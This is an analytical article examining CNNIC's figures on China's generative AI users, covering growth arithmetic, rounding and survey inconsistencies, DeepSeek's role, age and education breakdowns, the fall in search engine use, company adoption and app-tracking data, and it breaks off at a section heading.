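Growth for 2025 is the increase of 353 million divided by the 249 million users at the start of the year, which gives 1.418, or 141.8%. CNNIC's figure of 141.7% presumably comes from unrounded totals, since CNNIC rounds its survey results, according to a footnote in the 57th report. The figures for the first half of the year differ in the same way. TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million doubling in H1 2025* (2025) reports growth of 106.6%, while the rounded totals give 106.8%.

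The 353 million is a net increase. People who stopped using generative AI dropped out of the count, so more than 353 million must have started.

The number of users grew 107% in the first half-year and 17% in the second, which makes 142% over the full year (2.07 × 1.17 = 2.42). Adding the two rates gives 124%, which is too low because the 17% applies to a number that had already doubled.

Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse here. The share of the population using generative AI rose from 17.7% to 42.8%, an increase of 25.1 percentage points, or about 142% relative to the starting share. The number of users grew by about the same percentage because the population hardly changed. It is therefore wrong to write "adoption rose by 25%" or "adoption rose by 141.7 points", which would put the share well above 100%.

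CNNIC gives the difference as 25.2 points, although the published shares, 17.7% and 42.8%, differ by 25.1. Rounding also explains this. Exact shares of 17.66% and 42.84%, for example, would round to the published ones but differ by 25.18 points, which rounds to 25.2. Either number is acceptable, but a writer who quotes CNNIC should use 25.2, and one who prints both shares may prefer 25.1, since readers will do the subtraction.

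The surveys aren't precise enough to justify the decimal in 141.7%. CNNIC's maximum margin of error was 0.66 percentage points in December 2024 and 0.64 a year later. Given chance errors in both surveys, the true growth could be anywhere from about 134% to 150%. Most of that range comes from the earlier survey, because an error of 7 million is a larger share of 249 million than of 602 million.

The choice of dates matters even more. The number of users grew by 124% from June 2024 to June 2025, and by about 36% from June 2025 to June 2026. A report in late 2026 that China's user base "is growing by 141.7% a year" would be out of date, because the surge had mostly ended by the summer of 2025.

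### A shaky starting point

The June 2024 figure comes from CNNIC's own staff. 王, 郝 and colleagues (2024) reported in *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2024）* that 230 million people had used generative AI products, and took the 16.4% from CNNIC's 54th statistical report. Xinhua's *Generative AI product user base in China reaches 230 mln* (2024) reported the user figure in English.

This figure may not use the same definition as the 602 million. 王 and colleagues describe people who "said they had used" such products, and give no recall period. CNNIC gives none for the 249 million in December 2024 either, at least in the generative AI pages of the 55th report. It evidently regards that figure as comparable with the one for December 2025, since it puts both on one chart, but only the later figure has a stated six-month limit. If interviewers in December 2024 asked whether people had *ever* used generative AI,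 the 249 million includes some who had since stopped, and growth on the six-month definition was higher than 141.7%. The difference is probably small, because most Chinese chatbots had by then been open to the public for less than a year and a half.

In a footnote to the June 2024 report, 王 and colleagues also explain how interviewers asked about generative AI, which CNNIC's method appendices leave open. Interviewers named example products, such as ChatGPT, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen (now Qwen), instead of asking about "generative AI products", so an unfamiliar technical term can't have kept the June 2024 count down. If CNNIC asked the same way that December, the term can't explain why so few people had heard of generative AI then, either.

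A survey question that names examples can still miss some users. Doubao isn't among the examples in the footnote or the five products whose usage the 2024 report charts. Someone who used only Doubao might not have connected it with the names they heard. If CNNIC had added Doubao and DeepSeek to the examples by June 2025, the count would have risen somewhat even if people's behavior hadn't changed. CNNIC hasn't published the later wording, so nobody outside the organization can measure this effect.

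Other results also suggest that the two 2024 surveys are inconsistent with each other. The number of people who had heard of generative AI products fell from 350 million to 331 million in the second half of the year, even though there were more products and they were widely covered in the news. This drop of 1.3 percentage points of the population is more than chance would usually produce if the two samples were of similar size. Use among internet users aged 19 and under also fell, from 29.1% to 21.1%, while it rose in every age band from 20 to 59.

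Children and teenagers are hard to survey by phone, and either of those two percentages could be wrong. If the December 2024 rate for this group should have been 29.1%, the total for that month would be about 264 million, and growth in 2025 would be 128%. But the December 2024 survey's high figures for other online services suggest that its sample contained rather keen internet users, which would make 249 million too high and the growth figure too low.

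So the December 2024 figure could be off by 15 million or more in either direction. "More than doubled" is a much safer description of the growth than "141.7%". It would be wrong only if CNNIC missed at least 52 million users in December 2024 or heavily overcounted a year later.

### The 700 million figure

CNNIC's newest total is less well supported than the 602 million. Its policy institute released the total on 29 September 2026 in that year's report on generative AI, and the coverage says only that it is over 700 million users and over 50% of the population. In his Chinese story for Xinhua, 王 introduces the total with 据测算, "according to calculations". Xinhua's English version, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), omits this phrase.

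CNNIC calculates all its totals by multiplying a share from its survey by the population. The phrase is still a reason for caution, because in the 57th report CNNIC uses the same verb, 测算, for a figure that doesn't come directly from the survey, the 91.8% it supplies as the ITU's indicator of internet use. It doesn't use the verb for the 602 million.

The state broadcaster, CCTV, reported the same day that CNNIC had used its latest survey data, but part of the report seems to rely on an older survey. CCTV lists the shares of users who use generative AI for four purposes, from answering questions (76.0%) to preparing work summaries and slides (32.5%), and all four are identical to the December 2025 figures. Even if people's habits hadn't changed, a new sample of some 10,500 users would match any given share to one decimal place only about 6% of the time. All four matching by chance is so unlikely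 that CNNIC almost certainly reprinted the old shares.

Other numbers in the report look new. CCTV reports that 38.7% of internet users had bought smart devices online in the past half-year, compared with 39.4% for "smart products" in the 57th report. The categories differ slightly, but the figure was at least not copied from the earlier report. CNNIC may have run a survey in mid-2026 without updating the question about purposes of use, or it may have estimated the total from earlier data.

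A simple projection would give the same result. The number of users grew by 16.9% in the second half of 2025. Another six months at that rate would bring it to 704 million in June 2026, or 50.1% of the population, just over both thresholds. This doesn't prove that the published figure is a projection, since a real survey could also have found steady growth. But it means readers can't tell from the published figure whether growth had slowed down or sped up.

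By CNNIC's usual numbering, survey results for June 2026 would appear in a 58th statistical report, but neither Xinhua nor CCTV mentioned such a report in September. The autumn figure may still come from a regular survey, as there is precedent for this. The 2024 generative AI report took its rate from that summer's statistical report, and the 36.5% announced in October 2025 later appeared in the 57th report as a regular survey result. If CNNIC did the same in 2026, its next year-end report should include an exact share for June. Until then, a careful writer can say only "over 700 million in mid-2026, by CNNIC's calculation".

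The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies leads the writing of a yearly "blue book" on China's internet. It released the new edition at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026, five weeks after CNNIC's announcement, and the book seemed to put the number of users back down. Xinhua's official notice, *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026), contains no user figure, but a newspaper story about the same book, 欧阳's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿* (2026), has "over 600 million" users in its headline.

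The text under the headline gives 602 million and 42.8% for the end of 2025, so the blue book only repeats the older count and there was no fall. This is a little curious, because the Academy used June 2026 data for the number of AI services. It may have finished the user section before CNNIC's announcement, or it may have preferred a figure backed by a published survey.

### DeepSeek and the jump in early 2025

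DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. People could use it for free in DeepSeek's app, and companies could download it and build it into their own products. By the end of the month, the app was at the top of Apple's download charts in China and the United States.

Within weeks, many people could use a DeepSeek model in an app they already had. In February 2025 Tencent began to offer R1 in Yuanbao and to test it in WeChat's search, and Baidu announced that it would add the model to its search engine. Phone makers also put it into their assistants. The rise in AI-generated content on Baidu's result pages between January and April fits this timing.

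Most of the leading assistants were free, or became free that spring, when Baidu stopped charging for the better version of Ernie Bot. But low prices can't fully explain the growth. 王 and colleagues note that the big technology companies had already sharply cut the price of using their models in 2024. Those cuts benefited businesses that build on the models more than people who chat with them, though they also made free assistants cheaper to offer.

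The best evidence for DeepSeek's importance is how slowly CNNIC's count grew just before DeepSeek became famous. By the second half of 2024, models were cheap, companies had launched many products, and 16 provincial-level governments or their main cities had published plans to promote AI. Yet the count rose by only 19 million in that half-year, then by 266 million in the next. DeepSeek's sudden fame in early 2025 is the obvious candidate to explain the difference.

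That argument relies on timing, and it has gaps. CNNIC counts users only twice a year, so the series can't show whether people started in February, right after the release, or in May. Earlier price cuts and product launches may also have taken several months to have an effect. And DeepSeek shared the lead in the first half of 2025 with Doubao, which runs on ByteDance's own models. Some people may have heard about DeepSeek in the news and then tried a different chatbot, in which case DeepSeek caused growth that its own user numbers don't reflect. Settling this would require a survey question about when and why people first used generative AI.

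The growth was real, even if changes in the survey exaggerated it. QuestMobile found that the total time people spent in AI apps rose 176.7% between December 2024 and December 2025, and its records don't depend on how an interviewer words a question.

### Phones, older users and the slower second half

CNNIC says phone makers' built-in assistants played a large part in spreading generative AI. It doesn't report how many users had them in December 2024, so we can't tell how much their use grew. On their own, they would account for less than a quarter of the increase in users, even if all of the roughly 84 million users without a generative AI app had started in 2025 and used only a phone's assistant. Some people may have tried a built-in assistant before downloading an app, but CNNIC has no data on which they used first.

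Growth in the second half of 2025 came mostly from people aged 40 and over. Newsgd gives the share of users under 40 in June, and you can calculate the December share from the 57th report.

| Age | June 2025 | December 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 384 million | 420 million | 35 million |
| 40 and over | 131 million | 182 million | 52 million |

The younger group grew by 9% and the older one by 39%. By December, about three-quarters of internet users under 40 were already using generative AI. Much of the slowdown happened because fewer young people were left to start using it. The number of users aged 60 and over rose by 9.4 million, to 30.9 million.

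CNNIC suggests that voice and image functions help older people and those with little schooling, who may find it hard to type. This is plausible, since they can speak a question or photograph a medicine label instead. But CNNIC doesn't report how these newer users interact with the software, so its explanation is untested.

Work and study probably added users more gradually. In December 2025, 13.9% of employed internet users told CNNIC that their job was connected with AI, up 3.1 points from June. 38.1% of students in higher education had a major or some courses related to AI. People who encounter AI at work or in class have a practical reason to keep using it after news coverage fades, but neither figure measures how many were new users.

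The promotions around the Spring Festival of 2026 did not affect the 602 million figure. Alibaba, Tencent and other companies gave away cash and vouchers through their assistants that February to attract users, but CNNIC's count was for December 2025, and it published the result before the holiday began. The promotions could only have affected the figure for mid-2026. Under the six-month rule, someone who opened an assistant once in February to claim a voucher, and asked it to do something, would still count as a user in June. We don't know how many people did this, and if CNNIC projected the 700 million from earlier data, that total doesn't measure the effect of the promotions.

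### More services, but few foreign ones

CNNIC's report for mid-2025 also described a rapid increase in products and a widening range of uses, according to *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025). Readers can use filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to check whether products and users increased at the same time.

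The yearly totals come from CNNIC, the March 2025 count from China Daily's *China's records growth in internet users and AI technology* (2025), the August 2025 count from TechNode, and the June 2026 count from 欧阳. The monthly averages are calculated as if each count were from the end of the month.

| Date | Services filed so far | Average per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
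| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| March 2025 | 346 | 15 |
| August 2025 | 538 | 38 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 53 |
| June 2026 | 924 | 29 |

Filings and users didn't rise together. In 2024 the number of filed services almost quintupled, while the number of users grew by 8% in the half-year for which there is a comparison. Companies completed only 44 filings in the first quarter of 2025, when DeepSeek became famous. The pace of filing was highest in the last months of that year, after growth in users had slowed. Companies seem to have rushed to file services because the public had become interested, though filing takes time and some of these products must have been in preparation for months.

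The number of applications that use a model someone else has filed grew even faster. Companies had registered 105 of them by the end of 2024, 435 a year later and 573 by June 2026. These products are the most likely to have benefited from DeepSeek's free model, since their makers don't need to train their own.

The filing counts don't show whether anybody uses a service, and one company may file several. CNNIC counted 309 filed services on the CAC's list in November 2024 but 302 at the end of December, so either the CAC removed some or the two counts followed different rules.

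Foreign services face much higher barriers. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and internet controls block its website. According to 王 and colleagues, 7.0% of internet users told CNNIC in June 2024 that they had used ChatGPT, compared with 11.5% for Ernie Bot. That would be about 77 million people, or a third of all generative AI users at the time, which seems very high for a blocked product. Some people do get around the controls. Others had probably used a Chinese app that borrowed ChatGPT's name or ran on OpenAI's technology, or said yes because they recognised the name.

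China Daily reported in October 2025 that more than 90% of users prefer domestic models, but the main foreign products are so hard to reach that this figure doesn't measure taste alone.

The barriers to foreign services existed before 2025 and stayed in place, so they can't by themselves explain a sudden rise. They help explain why Chinese companies gained nearly all the new users. They may also have held the numbers down in 2023 and 2024, when the most talked-about chatbot was hard for most people in China to access. DeepSeek then gave them a famous chatbot they could easily download.

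### The AI Plus plan and its targets

The State Council published its "AI Plus" plan on 26 August 2025, after three-quarters of the year's increase in users had happened. The plan can't have caused that part, and the remaining four months were a short time for a policy document to change what tens of millions of people do on their phones.

王 and colleagues point out that the government had already called for an "AI Plus" programme in its work report of early 2024, before DeepSeek's model appeared. This encouragement may well have made companies, schools and local authorities readier to adopt the model. CNNIC reports that government departments across the country connected their systems to Chinese open models in 2025, for office work and public services. But CNNIC's data don't separate the effect of policy from that of better and more famous products.

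The plan has two targets that readers could easily confuse with CNNIC's figure. The adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, AI agents and other applications" should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers and glasses. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as comparing flights and booking one.

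Lining up 42.8% in December 2025, over 50% in mid-2026 and 70% in 2027 doesn't show that China is on course, because CNNIC's rate doesn't measure these targets. It doesn't capture whether users own an AI device or have ever used an agent. The State Council also didn't define what the 70% is a share of, which could be people, households, companies or devices sold.

The State Council seems to have had something other than CNNIC's rate in mind. For 70% of the whole population to be users in CNNIC's sense, China would need 983 million users, or 87% of today's internet users, which is conceivable. But 90% would be 1.26 billion people, well above the 1.125 billion who now use the internet.

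The 57th report does contain figures closer to the subject of the targets. In December 2025, 26.9% of internet users went online through wearable devices and 20.8% through smart home devices, although many of these devices contain no generative AI. The share of industrial companies using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to a survey by the market research firm IDC that CNNIC cites. The device and company figures have different bases from each other and from the 42.8%, and CNNIC presents none of them as progress towards the 70%.

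## Who the users are and what they use it for

In December 2025, people aged 19 or under were the largest age group among China's generative AI users, making up 26.4% of the 602 million, or about 159 million people. Internet users in their twenties were the most likely to use it. Nearly nine in ten did, compared with fewer than one in five of those aged 60 and over. Most users ask it questions. These figures describe individuals, so they are weak evidence of how far Chinese companies have adopted AI.

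### Share of users and rate of use

News stories usually give a group's share of users, such as the percentage of generative AI users who are in their twenties. The rate of use is the percentage of people in their twenties who use generative AI. A group's share depends heavily on its size. China has 70 million more internet users in their fifties than in their twenties, so the older group could include as many generative AI users even if its rate of use were much lower.

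CNNIC publishes each age group's share of generative AI users, but not the percentage of internet users in each group who use generative AI. Readers can calculate these rates because the 57th report also gives the ages of all internet users. People in their twenties make up 21.3% of the 602 million generative AI users, or 128 million, and 12.8% of the 1,125 million internet users, or 144 million. Dividing 128 million by 144 million gives a rate of 89%. The June column repeats this calculation with the age breakdown in CNNIC's October 2025 report on generative AI and the internet user figures in its 56th report.

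| Age | Share of AI users, Dec 2025 | AI users | Internet users | Rate of use, Dec 2025 | Rate of use, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 26.4% | 159 million | 204 million | 78% | 83% |
| 20 to 29 | 21.3% | 128 million | 144 million | 89% | 75% |
| 30 to 39 | 22.0% | 132 million | 208 million | 64% | 48% |
| 40 to 49 | 15.1% | 91 million | 181 million | 50% | 36% |
| 50 to 59 | 10.1% | 61 million | 214 million | 28% | 21% |
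| 60 and over | 5.1% | 31 million | 173 million | 18% | 13% |

The rates assume that everyone who uses generative AI is also an internet user, and that CNNIC weighted both age breakdowns the same way. Rounding can move a rate by about half a point, and chance by one or two points. We can check the method against one published figure. CNNIC says the rate among internet users aged 60 and over rose by 4.5 points in the second half of 2025, and the calculation gives 4.3.

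These are rates among internet users, which matters most for the oldest group because only 52.0% of people aged 60 and over were online in June 2025, according to CNNIC. That implies about 310 million people of that age in total, roughly one in ten of whom used generative AI by December.

### The doubtful figures for children

The table shows the youngest group shrinking from 174 million users to 159 million in half a year. It seems unlikely that 15 million children and teenagers gave up generative AI while every other age group was taking it up, so the June figure was probably too high.

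Arithmetic suggests this. In June 2025 China had 154 million internet users aged 10 to 19. Even if all of them used generative AI, another 20 million users would have to be aged six to ten, which is 37% of the children that age who were online. If 90% of the older group used it, the share among the younger children would have to be 65%.

The same survey also found surprisingly many young programmers. In June, 14.4% of internet users aged 10 to 19 said they could write computer programs proficiently, compared with 6.4% six months earlier and 7.1% six months later. The true share is very unlikely to have doubled and then halved within a year, so CNNIC probably reached an unusually keen group of young people that June.

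The December figure is less extreme but still high. If teenagers used generative AI at the same rate as people in their twenties, about 42% of online children aged six to ten would also have to be users. CNNIC doesn't explain who answers the survey for children that young, so the 78% deserves less trust than the rates for adults.

CNNIC's October 2025 report includes results from a separate national survey of minors' internet use, conducted in September 2024, before DeepSeek became famous. Among pupils who were online, 13.9% in primary school, 23.2% in junior secondary school and 26.1% in senior secondary school had used generative AI. These results are consistent with the 21.1% that CNNIC's telephone survey found among people aged 19 and under in December 2024, and suggest that the 29.1% from June 2024 was too high.

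The rate for this group would then have roughly quadrupled in the first half of 2025, while the rate for people in their twenties rose from 41.5% to 75%. Some of that difference is probably due to an error in the June survey, but the effect on the national total is modest. If the rate for the youngest group had been 78% in June, China would have had about 504 million users instead of 515 million, and would have added 98 million in the second half of the year instead of 87 million.

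### Older and less educated users

Generative AI use rose most among people in their thirties and forties in the second half of 2025, by about 15 percentage points in each group. The rate among people aged 60 and over rose by far fewer points, but it started so low that the relative increase was about a third, compared with 18% among people in their twenties.

Whether older people are catching up depends on the measure. They make up a growing share of users, but the gap in usage rates between people in their twenties and those aged 60 and over widened from 62 to 71 percentage points.

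The education figures are harder to interpret, partly because CNNIC changed its categories. In June it listed users with junior college (8.6%) and university (28.9%) educations separately, and the largest single group was people with junior secondary schooling, at 29.8%. Newsgd described highly educated users as one of the core groups that June, although 62.5% of users had no college education. In December CNNIC combined everyone with at least a junior college education and described them as the main group, with 38.6% of users, or 232 million people.

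| Education | June 2025 | December 2025 | People, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school or less | 14.3% | 12.7% | 76 million |
| Junior secondary | 29.8% | 29.9% | 180 million |
| Senior secondary or vocational | 18.4% | 18.8% | 113 million |
| Junior college or above | 37.5% | 38.6% | 232 million |

CNNIC points out that the number of users without a college education grew by 48 million in six months. But the number with a college education grew faster, so the less educated group's share of users fell by one percentage point.

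The trouble is that many people in the less educated group are simply still at school. Without those aged 19 or under, it grew from about 148 million to 211 million, or 43%, while the number of college-educated users grew by 20%. Adults with less schooling therefore did catch up. (This treats everybody aged 19 or under as having no college education. Some are already students at one, which would make the 43% slightly too high.)

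### Men, women and occupations

Men made up 50.3% of users in December and women 49.7%. Because more men than women are online, the rate of use among internet users was slightly higher for women, at about 54% against 53% for men. In June, CNNIC had put women at 52.4% of users, but men accounted for about two-thirds of the users added between then and December. CNNIC does not explain the change, and a swing of nearly three points in six months may partly reflect who answered the phone survey.

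Students are by far the largest occupational group, at 30.1% of users, or about 181 million people. At least 22 million of them must be 20 or older, because only 159 million users are under 20.

| Occupation | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30.1% | 181 million |
| Company managers and staff | 16.2% | 98 million |
| Self-employed and freelance | 14.2% | 85 million |
| Retired or without work | 14.0% | 84 million |
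| Professional and technical staff | 7.6% | 46 million |
| Government and public institutions | 5.2% | 31 million |
| Shop and service workers | 3.3% | 20 million |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 2.3% | 14 million |
| Rural migrant workers | 1.9% | 11 million |
| Factory workers | 1.3% | 8 million |
| Other | 3.9% | 23 million |

Most of the 84 million people in the fourth group are under 60, although the group sounds like pensioners. Only 31 million users in total are aged 60 or over.

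Readers can't turn these shares into rates of use, because the 57th report doesn't break down all internet users by occupation. Factory workers may be a small share of generative AI users because few of them use it, because few people describe themselves as factory workers, or both. CNNIC also doesn't say how many of the 602 million live in rural areas, although it divides internet users into urban and rural.

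### What people use it for

About three-quarters of users use generative AI to answer questions. As with product types, they could name more than one purpose, and their answers don't show how often they use it for each one.

| Purpose | June 2025 | December 2025 | People, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 80.9% | 76.0% | 457 million |
| Images and video | 33.0% | 47.8% | 288 million |
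| Text | 36.0% | 37.6% | 226 million |
| Work summaries, meeting notes and slides | 29.7% | 32.5% | 196 million |
| Everyday assistance | 30.0% | 30.6% | 184 million |
| Entertainment | 23.6% | 30.1% | 181 million |
| Code | 10.3% | 10.8% | 65 million |

The share of users who ask questions fell, but the number who do rose by about 41 million because the total number of users grew. The average user named 2.4 purposes in June and 2.7 in December.

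The big change is in images and video, which gained 118 million users. The total grew by only 87 million, so some existing users must have started using AI for images and video too. Image and video tools improved a good deal in 2025, but part of the increase may come from a change in wording. The label on the June chart means "generate images and video", while the December one means "generate or process" them. Someone who used AI to touch up a holiday photo fits the second description better.

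The label for text covered both generating and processing on both dates, and its share hardly moved, so the change in wording could well explain the growth. But entertainment also rose by 6.5 points with no change to its label, and people often make pictures for fun, so at least some of the growth is probably real. The changes in everyday assistance and code are small enough to be due to chance.

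The 65 million people who used generative AI for code outnumber the 53 million internet users who told CNNIC they could program proficiently. Another 163 million said they had a basic grasp of programming. Many of those using AI for code are therefore likely to be learners and amateurs.

Studying is not among the seven purposes, which is a strange omission when students are the largest group. A pupil who asks about a maths problem presumably counts under answering questions. The 2024 survey of minors did ask about study. It found that 15.2% of all internet users under 18 had used generative AI to learn things outside the curriculum, 10.8% to do homework and 10.4% just out of curiosity. The rate of use was no higher than 26.1% at any type of school, so at least four in ten of the minors who used generative AI had tried it for homework.

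That share may have changed since. CNNIC's October 2025 report describes national guidelines, issued in May 2025, that forbid pupils from handing in AI-generated answers as their own homework. Pupils who do so now have a reason not to admit it when a survey interviewer calls.

### The fall in search engine use

If 457 million people ask generative AI questions, they may need search engines less. CNNIC's count of search engine users fell from 878 million to 782 million in 2025. CNNIC says that AI search products have affected the number of people using traditional search, but the evidence for that is mixed.

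| Date | Search engine users | Share of internet users |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 829 million | 80.3% |
| December 2022 | 802 million | 75.1% |
| December 2023 | 827 million | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | 878 million | 79.2% |
| June 2025 | 777 million | 69.2% |
| December 2025 | 782 million | 69.5% |

All of the decline in search engine users came in the first half of 2025, when the number of generative AI users more than doubled. In the second half, generative AI gained another 87 million users, but search engines also gained 5 million. If chatbots were steadily replacing search, the number of search users should have kept falling.

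Search use had also dropped by five points in 2022, before Chinese companies released their chatbots. Other services lost users too in the first half of 2025, including about 62 million each for online literature and online education, according to CNNIC. These losses fit the other signs that the December 2024 survey reached unusually active internet users.

December 2023 is a better starting point. Between then and December 2025, online shopping, literature and travel booking each changed by no more than a percentage point, and online payment rose. Search fell by six percentage points, or 45 million people. So the decline in search is real, but it is probably about half the published fall of 96 million.

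Even 45 million is a lot of people to have stopped searching altogether. Someone who now asks Doubao most things but looks up a phone number on Baidu every few weeks should still count as a search engine user. Baidu's records don't show people leaving, either. Its app had 724 million monthly users in March 2025, 7% more than a year earlier, according to company accounts cited by CNNIC. The app offers more than search, so this isn't conclusive.

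Some people may have changed what they call the activity. CNNIC said in October 2025 that Doubao and Yuanbao were in essence turning into search engines with added writing and office functions. Baidu, meanwhile, was answering more queries with AI text. With products this similar, someone surveyed by phone could reasonably describe what they do as using either a search engine or generative AI.

AI probably explains a good part of the 45 million, through a mix of people who search less and people who no longer think of what they do as searching. CNNIC collects answers about both AI and search engine use in the same interviews, so it could narrow this down by publishing how many of those who ask AI questions also use a search engine.

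### AI in companies

The 602 million figure counts people, so it doesn't show how many companies use AI. An accountant who pastes a letter into a chatbot on her own phone is a user, even if her employer has never bought any AI software. A factory may have a model that checks parts for defects, but the survey might record no users there if nobody on the production line thinks of themselves as using generative AI.

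Cao's headline credits small and medium-sized businesses with part of the surge in AI use. The story's only figure for such businesses is 254,000 new companies developing AI software in the first quarter of 2025. These companies make AI products, so the figure doesn't show how many other businesses use them.

Two figures for industry do count companies, and they seem to contradict each other. According to the 57th report, 47.5% of industrial companies were using large models or agents in 2025. According to coverage of CNNIC's September 2026 report, just over 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by June 2026.

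| | 47.5% | Over 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025, published by August | June 2026 |
| Companies | Industrial companies | Manufacturers above an official size threshold |
| Technology | Large models and agents | AI technology in general |
| Origin | Survey by IDC | CNNIC's 2026 report, as covered by CCTV |

CNNIC's footnote for the first figure credits IDC's survey and links to a 29 August 2025 page from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. China Daily (2025) had reported the same number four days earlier. The figure therefore covers at most the first eight months of 2025, although CNNIC printed it in a report on the whole year. Neither CNNIC nor China Daily reports how many companies IDC surveyed or how it chose them.

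The second figure is harder to trace because CCTV attributes it to CNNIC's report without naming an original source. The figure covers manufacturers "above designated size", an official category for companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. This category suggests that the figure is a government statistic, but doesn't show which department collected it or how.

The second figure is much lower than 47.5%, although three differences should make it higher: it is later, it leaves out the smallest companies, and it includes older kinds of AI as well as large models. The two sources must have surveyed very different companies or defined "using" AI differently.

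IDC's sample probably leaned towards large companies that already spend heavily on technology. China Daily reports that the share of companies using AI in several parts of the business rose from 1.7% to 35% in a year. About three-quarters of the companies with large models or agents had thus spread them across several operations, compared with fewer than a fifth in 2024. Such a rapid spread is much easier to believe of industry leaders than of ordinary factories. IDC separately says that more than 60% of leading Chinese companies have started using generative AI in core work such as research and customer service, which shows how much the results depend on the companies chosen. IDC may also have counted trials that the official figure leaves out.

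For manufacturers in general, "over 30%" is the safer figure to cite, provided the citation includes the date and the words "larger manufacturers". Any citation of the 47.5% figure should name IDC. Neither figure is much help in judging AI use among small businesses. CNNIC counts 64.69 million small and medium-sized businesses in China, and 73.6% of them are micro-enterprises, nearly all too small for the official category. CNNIC interviewed employees of such businesses for the 57th report, but published nothing on whether their employers use AI.

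Industrial companies use large models more for research and design (33% of applications) and management (32%) than for production (24%), according to the 57th report. This may partly explain why factory workers are such a small share of generative AI users, since the engineers and managers who use these models would appear in other rows of the occupation table.

Counts of people will probably become an even poorer guide to companies' use of AI as agents spread, because an agent that checks invoices overnight adds nobody to CNNIC's count. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants manufacturers to adopt agents as well as generative AI, according to its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. IDC expects Chinese companies to have more than 350 million active agents by 2031, with growth of over 135% a year, Dou reports in *China Enterprise AI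 Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports*. At that rate there would be only about 5 million today, so the forecast depends on five years of extremely fast growth.

### Jobs that involve AI

In CNNIC's own survey, 13.9% of employed internet users said in December 2025 that their work was related to AI. "Related to AI" could cover an engineer who trains models, a salesperson who sells AI phones and a clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot.

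Having a job related to AI seems to mean something narrower to most people than using AI at work. Even if all 1,125 million internet users had jobs, the 13.9% who say their job is related to AI would be 156 million people, and the true number must be much lower. Yet 196 million people used generative AI for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. Some of those were students preparing presentations, but many were probably office workers who don't regard their job as related to AI. The 13.9% is therefore a poor measure of how many people use AI at work.

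The other employment figures in the 57th report cover demand for specialists. China is short of more than 5 million people with AI skills, there are ten openings for each candidate, and demand for jobs such as algorithm engineer and data analyst more than doubled in a year. CNNIC takes these figures from state media. They cover jobs that AI creates, and CNNIC has no matching figure for jobs that AI eliminates.

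A few of its examples do show AI or robots taking over work. In government services, automatic sorting and checking of requests has replaced nearly half of the human work, and chatbots have taken over almost a third of enquiries. CNNIC presents this as freeing staff for more valuable tasks, but doesn't say how many staff there are now. CNNIC's October 2025 report describes job cuts more directly, though in a case involving robots and jobs outside China. A logistics centre in Japan cut its workforce from 90 to 40 after ordering 60 warehouse robots from a company in Shenzhen.

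Answers from employees of small and medium-sized businesses show little sign of mass layoffs. In December 2025, 79.2% said their company had kept or increased its staff over the previous six months, although only 62.3% said business had held steady or improved. CNNIC didn't publish reasons for the cuts at the other companies. It also asked only people who were still employed at these businesses, so the results exclude anyone AI had already replaced.

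## How the survey compares with recorded app use

Phone records suggest that about 335 million people used a native AI app, such as Doubao or DeepSeek, in December 2025. CNNIC's survey put generative AI users at 602 million as of the same month. Both figures can be right, because the survey covers six months and every kind of generative AI product, while the 335 million figure covers one month and only native apps. But the records suggest that far fewer than 602 million people use generative AI regularly.

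### How tracking firms count users

QuestMobile, the source of the app data in the 57th report, sells businesses databases on apps, advertising and AI products, according to its *Company Profile*. Firms like this generally use software on a sample of phones to record which apps the owners open and for how long, then scale the results up to the whole country.

If someone opened Doubao on a phone at least once in December, that phone counts as one of Doubao's monthly active users. If they opened it on 30 December, the phone also counts as one of the daily active users for that day. In a total for a whole category of apps, the firm should count each phone once, however many of those apps were opened on it.

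These records avoid survey respondents' memory errors, but a phone can record only that someone opened an app, not whether they asked it anything. Outsiders also can't judge how good the sample is. In the data notes to a report on the phone market, QuestMobile names five databases but gives no sample size or margin of error.

App tracking can also count a person with two phones as two users. QuestMobile counted 1.281 billion mobile internet users in September 2026, only 0.9% more than a year earlier, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). CNNIC's survey found 1.121 billion internet users in December 2025. Second phones may explain much of the difference, but CNNIC's count may also be too low. Its alternative rate of internet use, 91.8% of the population, would mean 1.289 billion people, which is close to QuestMobile's figure. When a child borrows a parent's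 phone, tracking makes the opposite error and counts two people as one user.

Companies' own figures often count accounts. Tencent reports 1.45 billion monthly accounts for WeChat, including its version for users abroad, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). QuestMobile puts WeChat at 1.154 billion monthly users, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026).

App counts leave out people who use AI only in a web browser, and 203 million people told CNNIC that they had used generative AI websites. A rival tracker, iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026), covers browser users by combining data on apps, websites and individuals' use of models through an API, the connection that lets one program call another. But it publishes the result as an index, where 100 is the average for the companies listed, so readers can rank the companies but can't work out how many users each has.

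International rankings have a different gap, which is Android use in China. The American firm Sensor Tower bases its estimates on Apple's and Google's app stores, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*. Google's store doesn't operate in mainland China, where most Android owners get their apps from phone makers' stores.

AI use inside other apps is the hardest to count. Tencent says its new WeChat assistant, Xiaowei, has 30 million daily users, although the company is still rolling it out. These users don't need a separate AI app, so a count of native AI apps can miss them all.

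### The calculation behind 335 million

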